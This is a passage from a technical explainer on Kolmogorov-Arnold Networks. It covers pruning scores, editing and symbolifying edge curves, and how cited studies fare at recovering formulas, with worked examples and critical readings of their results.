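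Node B shows the opposite mistake. Its value hardly changes, so unless the curve on its outgoing edge is very steep, that edge outputs about 0.30 for every input. Deleting B then shifts every prediction by about 0.30, and further training has to restore that constant elsewhere in the network. If the curve is very steep, B may carry information despite its tiny incoming score, and rescaling its edges would raise that score above the threshold without changing the function.

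The magnitude penalty discourages constant edges, especially in the original software, where each node has a trainable bias that can supply the same constant without a penalty. Networks trained with a weak penalty or none lack this protection. The problem hardly arises in an MLP, where a connection's contribution is constant only if its incoming value is constant or its weight is zero.

### Attribution scores

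*KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up to the original paper, replaces magnitudes with attribution scores, which measure variation and take the rest of the network into account. Write $E_{l,j,i}$ for the standard deviation of the output of edge $\phi_{l,j,i}$, and $N_{l+1,j}$ for the standard deviation of the node it feeds. Every output node starts with a score of 1. The calculation then works backwards through the layers, giving each edge a score $B$ and each node a score $A$:

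$$B_{l,j,i} = A_{l+1,j}\,\frac{E_{l,j,i}}{N_{l+1,j}}, \qquad A_{l,i} = \sum_j B_{l,j,i}$$

An edge scores highly if it accounts for much of the variation in the node it feeds and that node matters to the output. In the worked example, the edge from C to the output never varies, so it scores zero. Node C and the constant edge leading into it therefore score zero too.

The backward pass also corrects a more common error. An edge can carry a large, varying curve into a node whose outgoing edges are flat, so the curve has no effect on the output. *KAN 2.0* found many such edges in a network trained on $\exp(\sin(\pi x_1) + x_2^2)$, and the attribution scores gave a much cleaner diagram than the magnitudes. In the other test function, $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2 + (x_3^2+x_4^2)^2$, all four inputs matter equally. Magnitudes made $x_3$ and $x_4$ look more important than $x_1$ and $x_2$, while the attribution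 scores were equal.

The backward pass reaches the inputs, so it can also remove inputs that don't matter. It scores every edge, which makes automatic edge pruning straightforward. *API 7*, a tutorial for the later software, shows how to prune nodes, edges or both. The MetaBox documentation, which reproduces the reference text for that version, gives default thresholds of 0.01 for nodes and 0.03 for edges.

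Other papers build on single-edge pruning. *PH-KAN* (2026) removes edges whose score on the training data falls below a threshold. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) trains a second network to predict which KAN edges a pruning algorithm would remove. *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the magnitude and entropy penalties to a version of the attribution scores, so training itself favours edges that affect the output.

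An attribution score is only an estimate of the effect of removing an edge. It counts all the variation in a node as equally important to the next curve. Suppose $x$ is either 0 or 1, $y$ lies between −1 and 1, and a hidden node computes $10x + y$. If the next edge is a sine wave that repeats every 10 units, changing $x$ has no effect on the output, even though $x$ causes nearly all the variation in the node. If $x$ takes each value half the time and $y$ is evenly spread and independent of it, the edge from $x$ scores 0.99 and the edge from $y$ only 0.11. Deleting each edge in turn and measuring the change in the output would show that only the edge from $y$ affects it.

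### Scores that change with the data

Magnitudes and standard deviations are calculated from data, so the same trained network can get different scores on different data. In the software, they depend on the data the user last passed through the network, because each pass overwrites the stored values. Fan, Wang and colleagues examined how much this matters for the original magnitude scores and proposed an alternative called ShapKAN (*Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value*, 2026).

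They used four formulas:

- the product $x_1x_2$
- $\exp(J_0(20x_1) + x_2^2)$, where $J_0$ is a Bessel function, a wave that gradually dies away
- $\tanh(5(x_1^4 + x_2^4 + x_3^4 - 1))$, which switches sharply between two levels
- the familiar $\exp(\sin(\pi x_1) + x_2^2)$

For each one they trained a KAN of shape [$d$,5,1], where $d$ is the number of inputs, on inputs between −1 and 1. They then scored the five hidden nodes on data from the full range, the lower half and the upper half. They ran each experiment 50 times.

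The magnitude rankings changed considerably with the range. For the product, the first and second nodes scored 0.19 and 0.45 on the full range, but 0.56 and 0.28 on the lower half. The two highest-ranked nodes depended on the range for three of the four formulas. Under ShapKAN, the top two were the same on all three ranges for every formula.

The paper overstates the size of the changes, though. It highlights a node in the Bessel network whose magnitude score rose from 13% on the full range to 27% and 32% on the two halves. But the percentages for each half add up to about 160%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the node's three scores are 13%, 17% and 20%. Rescaling doesn't affect the changes in ranking.

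ShapKAN uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Imagine the players joining one at a time in random order. A player's Shapley value is the average change in the payoff when that player joins, over all possible orders:

$$\text{Shap}(i) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of players, and $S$ is the set of players who joined before $i$. In ShapKAN the players are the nodes of one layer, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the network's average output when only the nodes in $S$ are active. The method calculates Shapley values exactly for layers with fewer than eight nodes and estimates them for wider layers by sampling random joining orders.

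The output of each [$d$,5,1] KAN in this experiment is the sum of five edges, one from each hidden node. Adding a node therefore changes the average output by the average of its own edge, whichever other nodes are active, so the node's Shapley value is that average. The constant edge from C to the output in the worked example scores 0.20, while an edge that swings evenly between −1 and 1 scores zero. This is worse than the original magnitude, which at least gives the swinging edge a high score.

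The definition also does not guarantee stable scores. If an outgoing edge outputs $x$, its average is −0.5 on data spread evenly from −1 to 0, 0.5 on data from 0 to 1, and 0 on both together. The stable rankings are therefore specific to these networks. Constant offsets may help explain them, because an offset contributes the same amount on every range. Three of the four networks were trained without a sparsity penalty, so nothing discouraged large offsets. The missing penalty also means the comparison mostly tests magnitude scores outside the procedure they were designed for.

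ShapKAN chose somewhat better nodes to keep. Fan, Wang and colleagues removed the same number of nodes under each method and retrained the networks. The table gives the error on fresh data, with the standard deviation.

| Formula | Nodes left | Error, magnitude scores | Error, ShapKAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 2 | 0.00055 ± 0.00008 | 0.00031 ± 0.00005 |
| Bessel | 2 | 0.558 ± 0.030 | 0.536 ± 0.013 |
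| Sharp switch | 2 | 0.129 ± 0.041 | 0.109 ± 0.013 |
| $\exp(\sin(\pi x_1) + x_2^2)$ | 1 | 0.619 ± 0.015 | 0.612 ± 0.012 |

ShapKAN has the lower average error in every row, but the gap is larger than the spread of results under both methods only for the product. One hidden node is enough to compute the formula in the last row exactly, so an error of about 0.6 suggests that retraining failed to find the solution under either method and that the choice of node was not the main problem.

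The researchers also tried to recover formulas after scoring the nodes on half of the range. For the product, ShapKAN produced $x_1x_2$ plus a small constant, while magnitude scores produced an unrelated expression. For the sharp switch, ShapKAN recovered the tanh of a sum of fourth powers, but the coefficients were 1.6, 2 and 5 when all three should have been 5. In the other two cases, both methods kept the same node. Each test used a single trained network because a person had to guide the search for the formula.

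ShapKAN also beat magnitude pruning on census, handwritten-digit and Airbnb data. It scores only hidden nodes, so it can't identify which individual edges or inputs to remove.

### Pruning an MLP in the same way

One can also set any weight in an MLP to zero or delete any neuron, and researchers were doing so decades before KANs existed. The scores used to choose what to remove are closely related for the two networks. *Effective Model Pruning* (Wang, Guralnik and colleagues, 2026) describes Wanda, a method for pruning language models that scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by a measure of the size of the activations reaching it. If a KAN edge is a straight line $\phi(x) = wx$, its average magnitude is $|w|$ times the average of $|x|$, which is almost the same score.

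They introduced a rule for how many parts to keep and applied it to both kinds of network. The rule converts the scores into shares $p$ and keeps the top $1/\sum p^2$ parts, rounded down. Like the exponential of the entropy, this number estimates how many parts effectively share the total. For four MLPs trained on images of digits or clothing, removing neurons by this rule changed accuracy by between −0.13 and +1.87 percentage points. For a KAN of shape [784,64,10] trained on the digits, removing 17 of the 64 hidden nodes reduced accuracy from 97.15% to 94.36%.

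The experiment included only one KAN, which had a single hidden layer, while the MLPs were deeper and may have had more neurons to spare, so it doesn't show that KANs tolerate pruning less well. It also doesn't support the idea that KANs are especially easy to prune. Fan, Wang and colleagues likewise found that MLPs of similar size, pruned by weight magnitude, performed strongly on all three of their real datasets. A later section compares KANs and MLPs at the scale of a language model.

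A KAN pruned to three edges can still compute the running example, but an MLP pruned to three weights can't. Pruning therefore helps a reader of a KAN more than a reader of an MLP, provided that it leaves only a handful of curves.

### What pruning gains and what it costs

Removing 17 hidden nodes from the digit-recognition KAN reduced its edges from 50,816 to 37,318, still far too many to read. Bagrow and Bongard (2026) got further in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* by giving each edge a gate, a multiplier that training can push to zero, and adding a penalty for every open gate. They also let training choose how many layers to use. On a dataset about the strength of concrete, the network shrank from 351 contributing edges to 64, and the error went from 4.91 to 4.87 megapascals. Sixty-four curves are few enough to plot, but a person would still have to work out how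 they combine.

On ten standard test formulas, gates alone produced smaller networks than ordinary training, but with larger errors on every one. Bagrow and Bongard explain that removing edges doesn't reduce the number of layers a signal has to pass through. They give the example of fitting $\sin(x + y^2)$ with a KAN that has one layer more than it needs. Without gates, the network fitted the data fairly well, but none of its curves resembled a part of the formula. Adding gates produced a recognisable line and parabola in the first layer, but the sine was still spread over the other two. The sine appeared as a single curve only when training could also skip the surplus layer.

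Penalties can also distort the curves that remain. Suppose a KAN has a single edge and is trained on squared error plus $\lambda$ times the average magnitude of the edge's output. At an input where the correct output is $t$, a fully flexible curve takes the value $\phi$ that minimises $(\phi - t)^2 + \lambda|\phi|$. This value is $t$ moved towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or zero if $t$ is within $\lambda/2$ of zero. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the strength that Fan, Wang and colleagues used for their Bessel formula, the curve is 0.05 too close to zero almost everywhere and has false flat stretches wherever the true curve crosses zero. A reader could mistake those flat stretches for a threshold in the data.

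Retraining without the penalty can remove this distortion, but it can't always make up for lost edges. *PH-KAN* describes retraining as recovering only part of the lost performance. *Physical Analogue Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks based on Reconfigurable Nonlinear-Processing Units* (2026), which builds KAN edges out of electronic devices, reports substantial pruning on $\exp(\sin(\pi x_1) + x_2^2)$ with some loss of accuracy. The loss also varies from problem to problem. Bagrow and Bongard cut a KAN that predicts the Ikeda map, a standard chaotic system, from 48 edges to 16 without losing accuracy. On a model of a three-species food chain, every version with gates predicted less accurately than the full network, sometimes by a wide margin.

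## Editing edge curves and turning them into formulas

Once pruning has left only a few curves, a person can change part of a curve by hand or replace the whole curve with a named function, such as a sine or a logarithm. Replacing a curve with a named function is called symbolification, and if it works on every edge, it turns the network into an ordinary formula.

### What changing one coefficient does

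In the earlier example, the edge's grid has five intervals from −1 to 1, each 0.4 wide, and eight cubic humps. The sixth hump peaks at 0.6 with a height of two thirds. If the spline's scale factor is 1, adding 0.3 to that hump's coefficient raises the curve by 0.2 at 0.6, and by 0.05 at 0.2 and at 1. The curve does not change below −0.2.

This edit still covers 60% of the grid. With fifty intervals, one hump would span only 8% of it, but reshaping a broad stretch of the curve would require changing many coefficients together. A weight in an MLP gives even less control. A first-layer ReLU neuron is active on one side of a boundary, so changing its outgoing weight alters the value passed to the next layer for every input on that side.

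The edit is local only in the edge's input. If the edge runs from $x$ to the hidden node in the three-edge network for $\exp(\sin(\pi x) + y^2)$, the edit changes the output wherever $x$ is above −0.2, whatever $y$ is. The exponential magnifies the change by an amount that depends on both $x$ and $y$. At $x = 0.6$, the output rises from 2.59 to 3.16 if $y = 0$, and from 7.04 to 8.59 if $y = 1$.

Edits to the last edge are harder to target at specific inputs, because that edge receives only the hidden sum. A sum of 1 can come from $x = 0.5$ and $y = 0$, from $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, or from many pairs in between, so correcting the output for one of these pairs changes it for all of them.

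Liu and colleagues tested whether local curves help a network avoid catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they train on new ones. Each network had to learn a function with one input and one output, whose curve had five bell-shaped peaks, by training on the data around one peak at a time. The KAN's predictions changed only where the current data lay, so the earlier peaks remained, whereas the MLP's whole curve changed at every stage and the earlier peaks disappeared.

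They describe the example as extremely simple and doubt that it shows much about realistic problems, especially those with many inputs, where it is unclear what "local" should mean. A KAN for a one-input problem can be a single spline, so the example mainly demonstrates a property of splines.

The protection can fail with only two inputs. Suppose a network trains on examples with $x$ near 0.5, first with $y$ near −0.8 and then with $y$ near 0.8. The two batches are far apart, but they use the same coefficients on every edge from $x$, so the second batch can overwrite what the network learned from the first. More inputs make such overlaps more likely. If ten inputs are independent and evenly spread, and each has a grid of five intervals, two random examples share an interval on at least one input about 89% of the time.

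### Fitting a named function to a curve

To symbolify an edge, the software of Liu and colleagues records the edge's incoming values $x$ and outputs $y$ on sample data. For each candidate function $f$, it then looks for four constants that give

$$y \approx c\,f(ax + b) + d$$

Once $a$ and $b$ are fixed, linear regression gives the best $c$ and $d$, so the software searches only over $a$ and $b$. It does this by repeatedly trying a grid of values.

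The constants are necessary because a network can rescale and shift its curves without changing its output, so a trained edge rarely carries a function in its standard form. If the two first-layer edges of the running example carry $2\sin(\pi x) + 0.3$ and $2y^2 - 0.1$, the last edge has to carry $\exp(0.5u - 0.1)$, where $u$ is the hidden sum. The curves still match a sine, a square and an exponential after scaling and shifting, and substituting the first two formulas into the last cancels the extra constants.

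Liu and colleagues describe the full route through an imaginary user called Alice. She starts with a [2,5,1] network and trains it with the sparsity penalty, after which four of the five hidden nodes look useless. Automatic pruning removes them and leaves a [2,1,1] network with three curves. Alice recognises a sine, a parabola and an exponential, or asks the software for suggestions, and fixes each edge to the function she has chosen. Only the constants $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ on each edge can now change. She trains them until the error falls to the level of the computer's rounding errors, and a computer-algebra program prints the result:

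$$1.0\,e^{1.0y^2 + 1.0\sin(3.14x)}$$

The fall to rounding error is strong evidence that Alice has found the right formula, but the error can fall that far only when the data has no noise. With real measurements, the error stops falling at the noise level, and several different formulas may reach that level.

Ordinary symbolic regression searches for the whole formula directly from the data, often by mutating and recombining a large population of candidate expressions. With a KAN, that search can be split by edge. For three edges and 25 candidate functions, fitting one edge at a time takes 75 fits, whereas trying every combination would take 15,625.

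Liu and colleagues accept that symbolic regression is a reasonable choice for Alice's problem. They favor KANs because a failed symbolic regression leaves the user with nothing to work on, while the user can see and correct a KAN's curves at every stage. A spline can also fit a function that isn't on the list of candidates. When they trained a KAN on $\exp(J_0(20x) + y^2)$, where $J_0$ is a Bessel function, one edge learned the Bessel curve numerically. A symbolic search would have needed $J_0$ among its candidates. These are fair points about convenience, but they don't establish which approach finds the right formula more often.

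### Compiling a formula into a network

*KAN 2.0* also introduced a compiler for the reverse process, turning a known formula into a KAN. The compiler first parses the formula into a tree of operations. For $\sin(x^2) + y$, the tree has an addition at the top, with $y$ on one branch and the sine of the square of $x$ on the other. The second branch is longer, so the compiler lengthens the first with dummy edges that pass $y$ along unchanged. It then merges all occurrences of each variable into one input node. The compiler handled all 120 equations in the Feynman dataset, a collection of formulas from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks. Many of these equations contain products, which *KAN 2.0* represents with an extra kind of node that multiplies its incoming sums.

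A compiled network has no spare edges, so it can't learn much beyond the formula. Users can widen or deepen it with new edges whose functions start at zero. They then have to perturb those functions slightly, because training can't start on an edge that is exactly zero.

*KAN 2.0* learned Lagrangians, functions from which physicists derive a system's equations of motion, by compiling the textbook kinetic energy ($\tfrac12 v^2$ for a unit mass) into a network and then training it on data. Training was much more stable from this start than from a random one. For a pendulum, the velocity edge stayed a parabola and the position edge became a cosine. The software ranked each function first for its edge in its list of suggestions.

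For a particle close to the speed of light, training bent the parabola towards the correct relativistic energy, $(1-v^2)^{-1/2} - 1$, where $v$ is a fraction of the speed of light. The automatic fit failed to match the new curve because it tries only simple functions, and this one is a composition of two. The researchers guessed that the first function was a square, built a small [1,1,1] KAN with that function fixed, and trained only the second. The edge had already learned the right curve, but finding its formula took a good guess from someone who knew physics.

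### Why a good fit does not identify a law

A close match between a curve and a function is weak evidence when the curve covers a short range. Suppose an edge carries $e^x$ and receives only values between −0.5 and 0.5. The table compares $e^x$ with two other functions of the form $c\,f(ax+b)+d$.

| Function | Largest error from −0.5 to 0.5 | Value at $x = 3$ | Value at $x = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
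| $e^x$ | 0 | 20.1 | 22,026 |
| $1490.5\tanh(0.5x - 4) + 1490.5$ | 0.0009 | 20.0 | 2,626 |
| $0.509(x + 1.007)^2 + 0.484$ | 0.009 | 8.7 | 62 |

The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of a curve's variation that the fitted function reproduces. Both substitutes score about 0.9999 or better, but the three functions are very different laws. The exponential grows without limit, the tanh levels off just below 3,000, and the parabola turns around near −1 and rises again on the left.

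A trained spline is itself an approximation. Liu and colleagues call a test error below 0.01 reasonable for a whole network. If an edge curve were off by even a tenth of that, we could not use it to distinguish the exponential from the tanh.

When several functions fit an edge curve almost equally well, one could favour the simpler ones, and the standard software has a setting for this. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) switched it off in their experiments for *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. They argue that a hand-assigned simplicity score can determine the choice regardless of how well the whole network predicts, and can favour a simple but wrong function.

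*KAN 2.0* gives the example of a moving object's mass, $m_0/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$, where $m_0$ is its mass at rest and $\beta$ is its speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The researchers gave the network both $\beta$ and $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$ as extra inputs. After training from one random starting point, the network used $\gamma$ and ignored $\beta$, which is the simplest correct solution. After training from another, it used both. At low speeds $\gamma$ is close to $1 + \beta^2/2$, so the two inputs can partly substitute for each other. Both expressions equal about 1.005 at $\beta = 0.1$, but at $\beta = 0.8$ $\gamma$ is 1.67 and the approximation is 1.32.

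The researchers settled the question by testing each reading. They removed the edge from $\gamma$, retrained the network and got an error of 0.00065. They then went back to the saved network, removed the edge from $\beta$ instead and got an error of 0.000002. Such testing works well when there are two hypotheses to compare and one of them is right. A network with dozens of ambiguous curves would need far more tests.

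Fitting the edges one at a time also lets errors build up. In the running example, an $R^2$ of 0.995 allows a typical error of about 0.05 on the sine edge and 0.02 on the parabola, if the inputs are evenly spread. If both errors are positive at $x = 0.5$ and $y = 1$, the hidden sum is 2.07 instead of 2, and the output is 7.92 instead of 7.39, a 7% error from two fits that look excellent. Retraining may then bend the last edge to compensate, so that an exponential is no longer its best match. Sovrano and colleagues identify this as a reason edge-by-edge fitting can miss the correct formula even when the network has learned it.

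### Testing each replacement inside the network

Sovrano and colleagues propose judging a candidate function by its effect on the whole network. Their greedy method starts with the edge that has the highest importance score. It puts one candidate on that edge, trains the full network briefly, measures the prediction error on held-out examples and restores the original network. After trying every candidate, it keeps the one with the lowest error and moves to the next edge. The tanh and the exponential in the table above could still tie, but the method would reject a function that fits its own edge's curve and damages the rest of the network.

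The researchers tested the method on ten Feynman equations with a library of 25 functions. They trained networks with one hidden layer on up to 2,000 examples. They varied the width of the hidden layer, the strength of the penalty and the number of pruning rounds, and took the median squared error over these settings. They also tested FastKAN, a kind of KAN whose curves consist of Gaussian bumps instead of splines. The table shows four of the ten equations.

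| Feynman equation | Splines, edge by edge | Splines, in context | Gaussian bumps, edge by edge | Gaussian bumps, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.9.18 (gravitation) | 0.0992 | 0.000248 | 0.00105 | 0.000337 |
| I.12.1 | 9.49 | 0.0331 | 1.03 | 0.0212 |
| II.6.15a (field of a dipole) | 0.00258 | 0.00237 | 0.00223 | 0.00239 |
| II.34.29a | 0.000217 | 0.000672 | 0.0000305 | 0.000487 |

For gravitation, testing in context cut the median error by 99.8% with the same kind of spline. In-context methods had the lowest median error on seven of the ten equations. Edge-by-edge fitting with Gaussian bumps was best on the other three, and for II.34.29a testing in context made the result worse with either kind of curve. The choice of curve can evidently matter as much as the method used to match it to a formula.

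The greedy method's results also varied less between random starting points. On equation I.13.4, three runs of edge-by-edge fitting gave a mean squared error of 1,310 with a standard deviation of 2,210, while the greedy method gave 0.735 with a standard deviation of 0.394.

The greedy method uses much more computing. Each candidate gets 100 training steps, so one edge takes 2,500, while an ordinary training stage in this experiment takes 200. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the methods equal computing, so part of the improvement may come from the extra training.

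They also built a version that needs less compute, in which every edge starts as a weighted mixture of all 25 functions. Training adjusts the weights and gradually drops the weakest candidates, and the greedy method then chooses among the remaining five. At the standard settings, this version produced no usable network for two of the ten equations, and for two others it worked from only one of the three starting points. The researchers suspect that it dropped candidates before the weights had settled.

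All these figures measure prediction error. The researchers inspected the recovered formulas but did not count how many were correct, partly because the same function can be written in several ways, and formulas for distinct functions can match over the available range.

### Offering formulas during training

In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard extend the gates that they had used for removing edges. Each edge in their network, called S2KAN, is a sum of terms from a dictionary. Some are simple functions such as $x^2$ or a logarithm, some are sine and cosine waves, and one is a complete spline with its SiLU term. Every term has a gate that training can close. Apart from a tiny stabilising constant, training minimises

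$$\tfrac12\log(\text{MSE}) + \beta\,\frac{k\log n}{2n}$$

Here MSE is the mean squared error, $n$ is the number of training examples, $\beta$ is an adjustable strength and $k$ is the expected complexity of the open gates. A simple term counts as 1 and a spline as 15, its number of parameters at the grid size used. With 800 examples and $\beta = 1$, a simple term is worth keeping if it lowers the squared error by about 0.8%, while a spline has to lower it by about 12%. The network can therefore still use a spline where no short formula fits well enough.

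Bagrow and Bongard's introductory example is $\sin(x)/x$, which S2KAN and an ordinary KAN both learned as a product of two curves. S2KAN found $\sin(x)$ and $1/x$. The ordinary KAN predicted accurately, but neither of its curves had a short formula. This can easily happen with products, because multiplying one curve by almost any function and dividing the other by the same function leaves the product unchanged. When Bagrow and Bongard removed $1/x$ from S2KAN's dictionary, one of its splines still learned $1/x$ almost exactly in three of five runs, while the ordinary KAN's splines did so in none.

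The measure of success is symbolic fidelity, the share of a network's active edges that a short formula can reproduce to within a set tolerance. The table gives medians over 30 fits to each of four real datasets. Its last column gives the share of active edges that a single scaled and shifted function reproduces with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99.

| Dataset | Test $R^2$, KAN / S2KAN | Edges in use, KAN / S2KAN | Edges with a one-term formula, KAN / S2KAN |
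|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft wing noise | 0.911 / 0.912 | 30 / 26 | 14% / 33% |
| Concrete strength | 0.915 / 0.894 | 448 / 61 | 26% / 82% |
| Power plant output | 0.932 / 0.937 | 25 / 16 | 13% / 50% |
| Superconductor temperature | 0.696 / 0.682 | 30 / 16 | 3% / 25% |

S2KAN has a larger share of edges with a one-term formula on every dataset, with little change in accuracy. Bagrow and Bongard point out that the score somewhat favours S2KAN, because its training dictionary included the functions used for scoring ($x$, $x^2$ and sine).

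For concrete, they also checked whether the predictions made physical sense. Concrete normally gets stronger as it cures, but the ordinary KAN predicted that strength would drop by more than 1 megapascal at some age for 63.5% of recipes. S2KAN did so for 8.8%, though its average error was slightly higher. The two networks were also trained with different objectives, so the formulas may not be the reason for the improvement.

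In one S2KAN that the researchers traced in detail, the main path from concrete's age to its strength passes through a straight line in the logarithm of age, then through a line plus two trigonometric waves. Concrete doesn't strengthen and weaken in cycles, so although the waves are familiar functions, they only bend the line into the right shape between 3 and 365 days, much as spline coefficients would. Nothing guarantees sensible predictions outside that range.

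A model with high symbolic fidelity can also be less accurate. Bagrow and Bongard trained a KAN and an S2KAN on the chaotic three-species food chain. They compared the largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast nearby starting points drift apart. It was 0.00814 for the true system and 0.00666 for the median KAN, but the median for S2KAN at $\beta = 1$ was about zero, so the typical model was not chaotic. S2KAN's one-step prediction error was also about five times the KAN's, yet its median share of edges with a one-term formula was 100%, compared with 83% for the KAN. A weaker penalty restored most of the median exponent, but the result still varied between runs.

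On ten standard test formulas with three network shapes each, the ordinary KAN kept its typical error below 1% of the output's spread in 29 of 30 cases, and S2KAN did so in 23. One of S2KAN's failures got a perfect fidelity score because S2KAN closed every gate, and a network with no active edges scores 100% by convention. The formula in that case was $2\sin(x)\cos(y)$, and neither model could represent the product because the network had no hidden layer.

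### Neurons that choose their function

Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic—KAN*, go further and remove the splines altogether. Each unit of their network forms a weighted sum $s$ of all the values in the previous layer and applies one function from a library:

$$h = A\,f(\gamma s + \beta) + B$$

During training, each unit has several candidate weighted sums and a mixture of library functions. Gates gradually concentrate on one sum and one function, and a final step discards the rest. The finished unit is closer to an MLP neuron than to a KAN edge, since it combines its inputs before applying a nonlinear function. Unlike in an ordinary MLP, each neuron can have a different function with a recognisable name.

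The method recovered $x^2$ correctly, with a relative error of about 0.00001, by passing $x$ through the first layer and squaring it in the second. A harder target was

$$\frac{\sin(3x)}{1+x^2} + 0.4\cos(5x)$$

Here the error was 0.8%, and the six units became three sines, a cosine, a square and $1/(1+x^2)$. The right functions are there, but the network nests them in layers, and the result isn't the original formula.

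The same thing happened on a larger scale when Faroughi and colleagues used the network to solve a reaction–diffusion equation whose true solution is $\sin^3(6x)$. This equals $\tfrac34\sin(6x) - \tfrac14\sin(18x)$, so two sine units would have been enough. The network had 24 units, with no way to prune them in this experiment. On the range from −2 to 2, 13 of the units became sines or cosines, and the rest became exponentials, squares and straight lines. When the researchers doubled the range, 21 units became sines or cosines. They interpret this as progress towards the true form of the solution. One would also expect this result if several functions had been interchangeable on the shorter range.

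The network was still accurate. On the longer range, its relative error was 0.9%, compared with 21% for a KAN built from Chebyshev polynomials and 22% for an MLP, both trained on the same equation. It also estimated an unknown coefficient in the equation as 0.6985, close to the true value of 0.7. Faroughi and colleagues had supplied the form of the equation, so the network had to find only the solution and this coefficient.

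They say a standard deep KAN may be just as hard to understand as an MLP when written out as a formula. Their own 24-unit networks have the same problem, because every unit after the first layer takes a weighted sum of six earlier units.

None of these three studies ran an ordinary symbolic-regression program on the same problems. Sovrano and colleagues compared five KAN methods with each other, and Faroughi and colleagues compared theirs with networks that don't produce formulas. Bagrow and Bongard include a table comparing S2KAN's features with those of PySR, a widely used symbolic-regression program, and AI Feynman, a program designed for physics formulas. They say S2KAN has two features those programs lack, gradient-based training and a spline to fall back on, but they don't report a comparison of accuracy. So we still don't know whether using a KAN is a better way to find a formula than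 searching for one directly. The knot-theory and electron-localization formulas in a later section come from real research problems, but they don't settle this.

### A smaller network that is harder to read

People often assume that a smaller network is easier to understand. Liu and colleagues found a case where this is doubtful. In relativity, two velocities $u$ and $v$ in the same direction, measured as fractions of the speed of light, combine to give

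$$f(u,v) = \frac{u+v}{1+uv}$$

The researchers worked out by hand how a KAN could compute $(u+v)/(1+uv)$. Their design used five layers: two to multiply $u$ by $v$, one to take the reciprocal of $1+uv$, and two to multiply the result by $u+v$. When they trained and pruned a network, two layers were enough. The best pruned network had an error of 0.00119, close to the 0.00106 of their hand-designed network. The best MLP had a lower error than both, 0.00062.

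In hindsight they could explain the shorter network with a standard trick from relativity. Each velocity has a corresponding quantity called rapidity, and rapidities simply add up:

$$\frac{u+v}{1+uv} = \tanh(\operatorname{artanh} u + \operatorname{artanh} v)$$

The paper prints arctan, the inverse tangent, where the formula needs artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent. Two velocities of 0.5 should combine to 1/1.25 = 0.8. With artanh, each has a rapidity of 0.549, and the tanh of their sum is 0.8. With arctan, each term is 0.464 and the result is 0.729. Scaling can't fix the error, because artanh gets steeper as the velocity grows from zero while arctan gets flatter.

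Liu and colleagues suggest that a physicist who had never heard of rapidity could discover it from such a network. That would be a gain in understanding, but the physicist would first have to recognise an unfamiliar curve and work out why adding two of them is useful. The five-layer network is longer, but every step is an operation taught at school. Across the Feynman equations, automatically found networks were usually smaller than hand-built ones. The researchers say this may make interpretation subtle, with information "squashed into a smaller space than what we are comfortable with".

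Even the two-layer network may not represent rapidity cleanly. The identity needs only one hidden node and three edges, but the pruned network had shape [2,2,1], with six edges. The artanh curve also goes to infinity as the velocity approaches the speed of light, which no spline can reproduce. Training may have found six other smooth curves that together give nearly the same answers, so a reader would have to fit a formula to each curve and test it before concluding that the network adds rapidities.

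## From an edge curve to an explanation of an output

A KAN with no hidden layer only adds up its curves, so reading them is enough to explain any output. Suppose a KAN of shape [2,1] predicts the price of a house from its area and age. If the area curve gives 300 thousand dollars and the age curve gives −40 thousand, the prediction is 260 thousand. Increasing the area from one value to another changes the prediction by the same amount whatever the house's age. Each curve therefore shows the whole effect of its input on the output, apart from a constant. The constant is arbitrary because raising the area curve by 10 thousand dollars and lowering the age curve by the same amount changes no prediction. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) fixes the constants by centring the curves.

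### The same curves without a KAN

Statisticians have fitted additive models like this one since the 1980s as generalised additive models. *KAPLAN* (2026), which applies KANs to survival data, notes that its single-layer version is a generalised additive model. Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, describe two newer related models. Neural additive models, which date from 2021, give each input its own small neural network and add up the outputs. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from many small decision trees and also adds surfaces for selected pairs of inputs.

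The small networks in a neural additive model can be ordinary MLPs. Each has a single input, so one can plot it like a KAN edge. Splines on the edges are therefore only one way to get readable curves.

*Interpretable Clinical Classification with Kolgomorov-Arnold Networks* (Almodóvar, Apellániz et al., 2025) compared an additive KAN called KAAM with a neural additive model on three medical datasets. On two of them, the neural additive model missed every positive case. It was still 90% accurate on the heart-disease data, because only about 9% of the people had the disease. On the third dataset, for breast cancer, it was 92% accurate and KAAM was 96% accurate, with overlapping confidence intervals. Because the neural additive model failed to train on two of the three datasets, the comparison doesn't show whether splines make better additive curves. Logistic regression, which gives each input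 a straight line, ranked the heart patients about as well as KAAM did. Curves mattered much more for sorting people into seven weight classes, where KAAM was 95% accurate and logistic regression was 70% accurate.

Even in an additive classifier, an input's effect on the probability depends on the other inputs, because the curves add up to a score that a fixed nonlinear function then turns into a probability. With two classes the score is the log-odds, so a contribution of +1 takes one patient from 50% to 73% and another from 5% to 12.5%. With three or more classes, the same input can raise a class's probability for one patient and lower it for another. Suppose an input adds 1 to the score for class A, 3 to the score for class B and nothing to the score for class C. For a patient whose three scores were equal, the probability of A falls from 33% to 11%. For a patient whose score for B was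 10 points below the other two, it rises from 50% to 73%. Almodóvar and colleagues plot probabilities for one patient at a time, holding the other inputs at that patient's values, so the plot may look different for another patient.

### What a second layer changes

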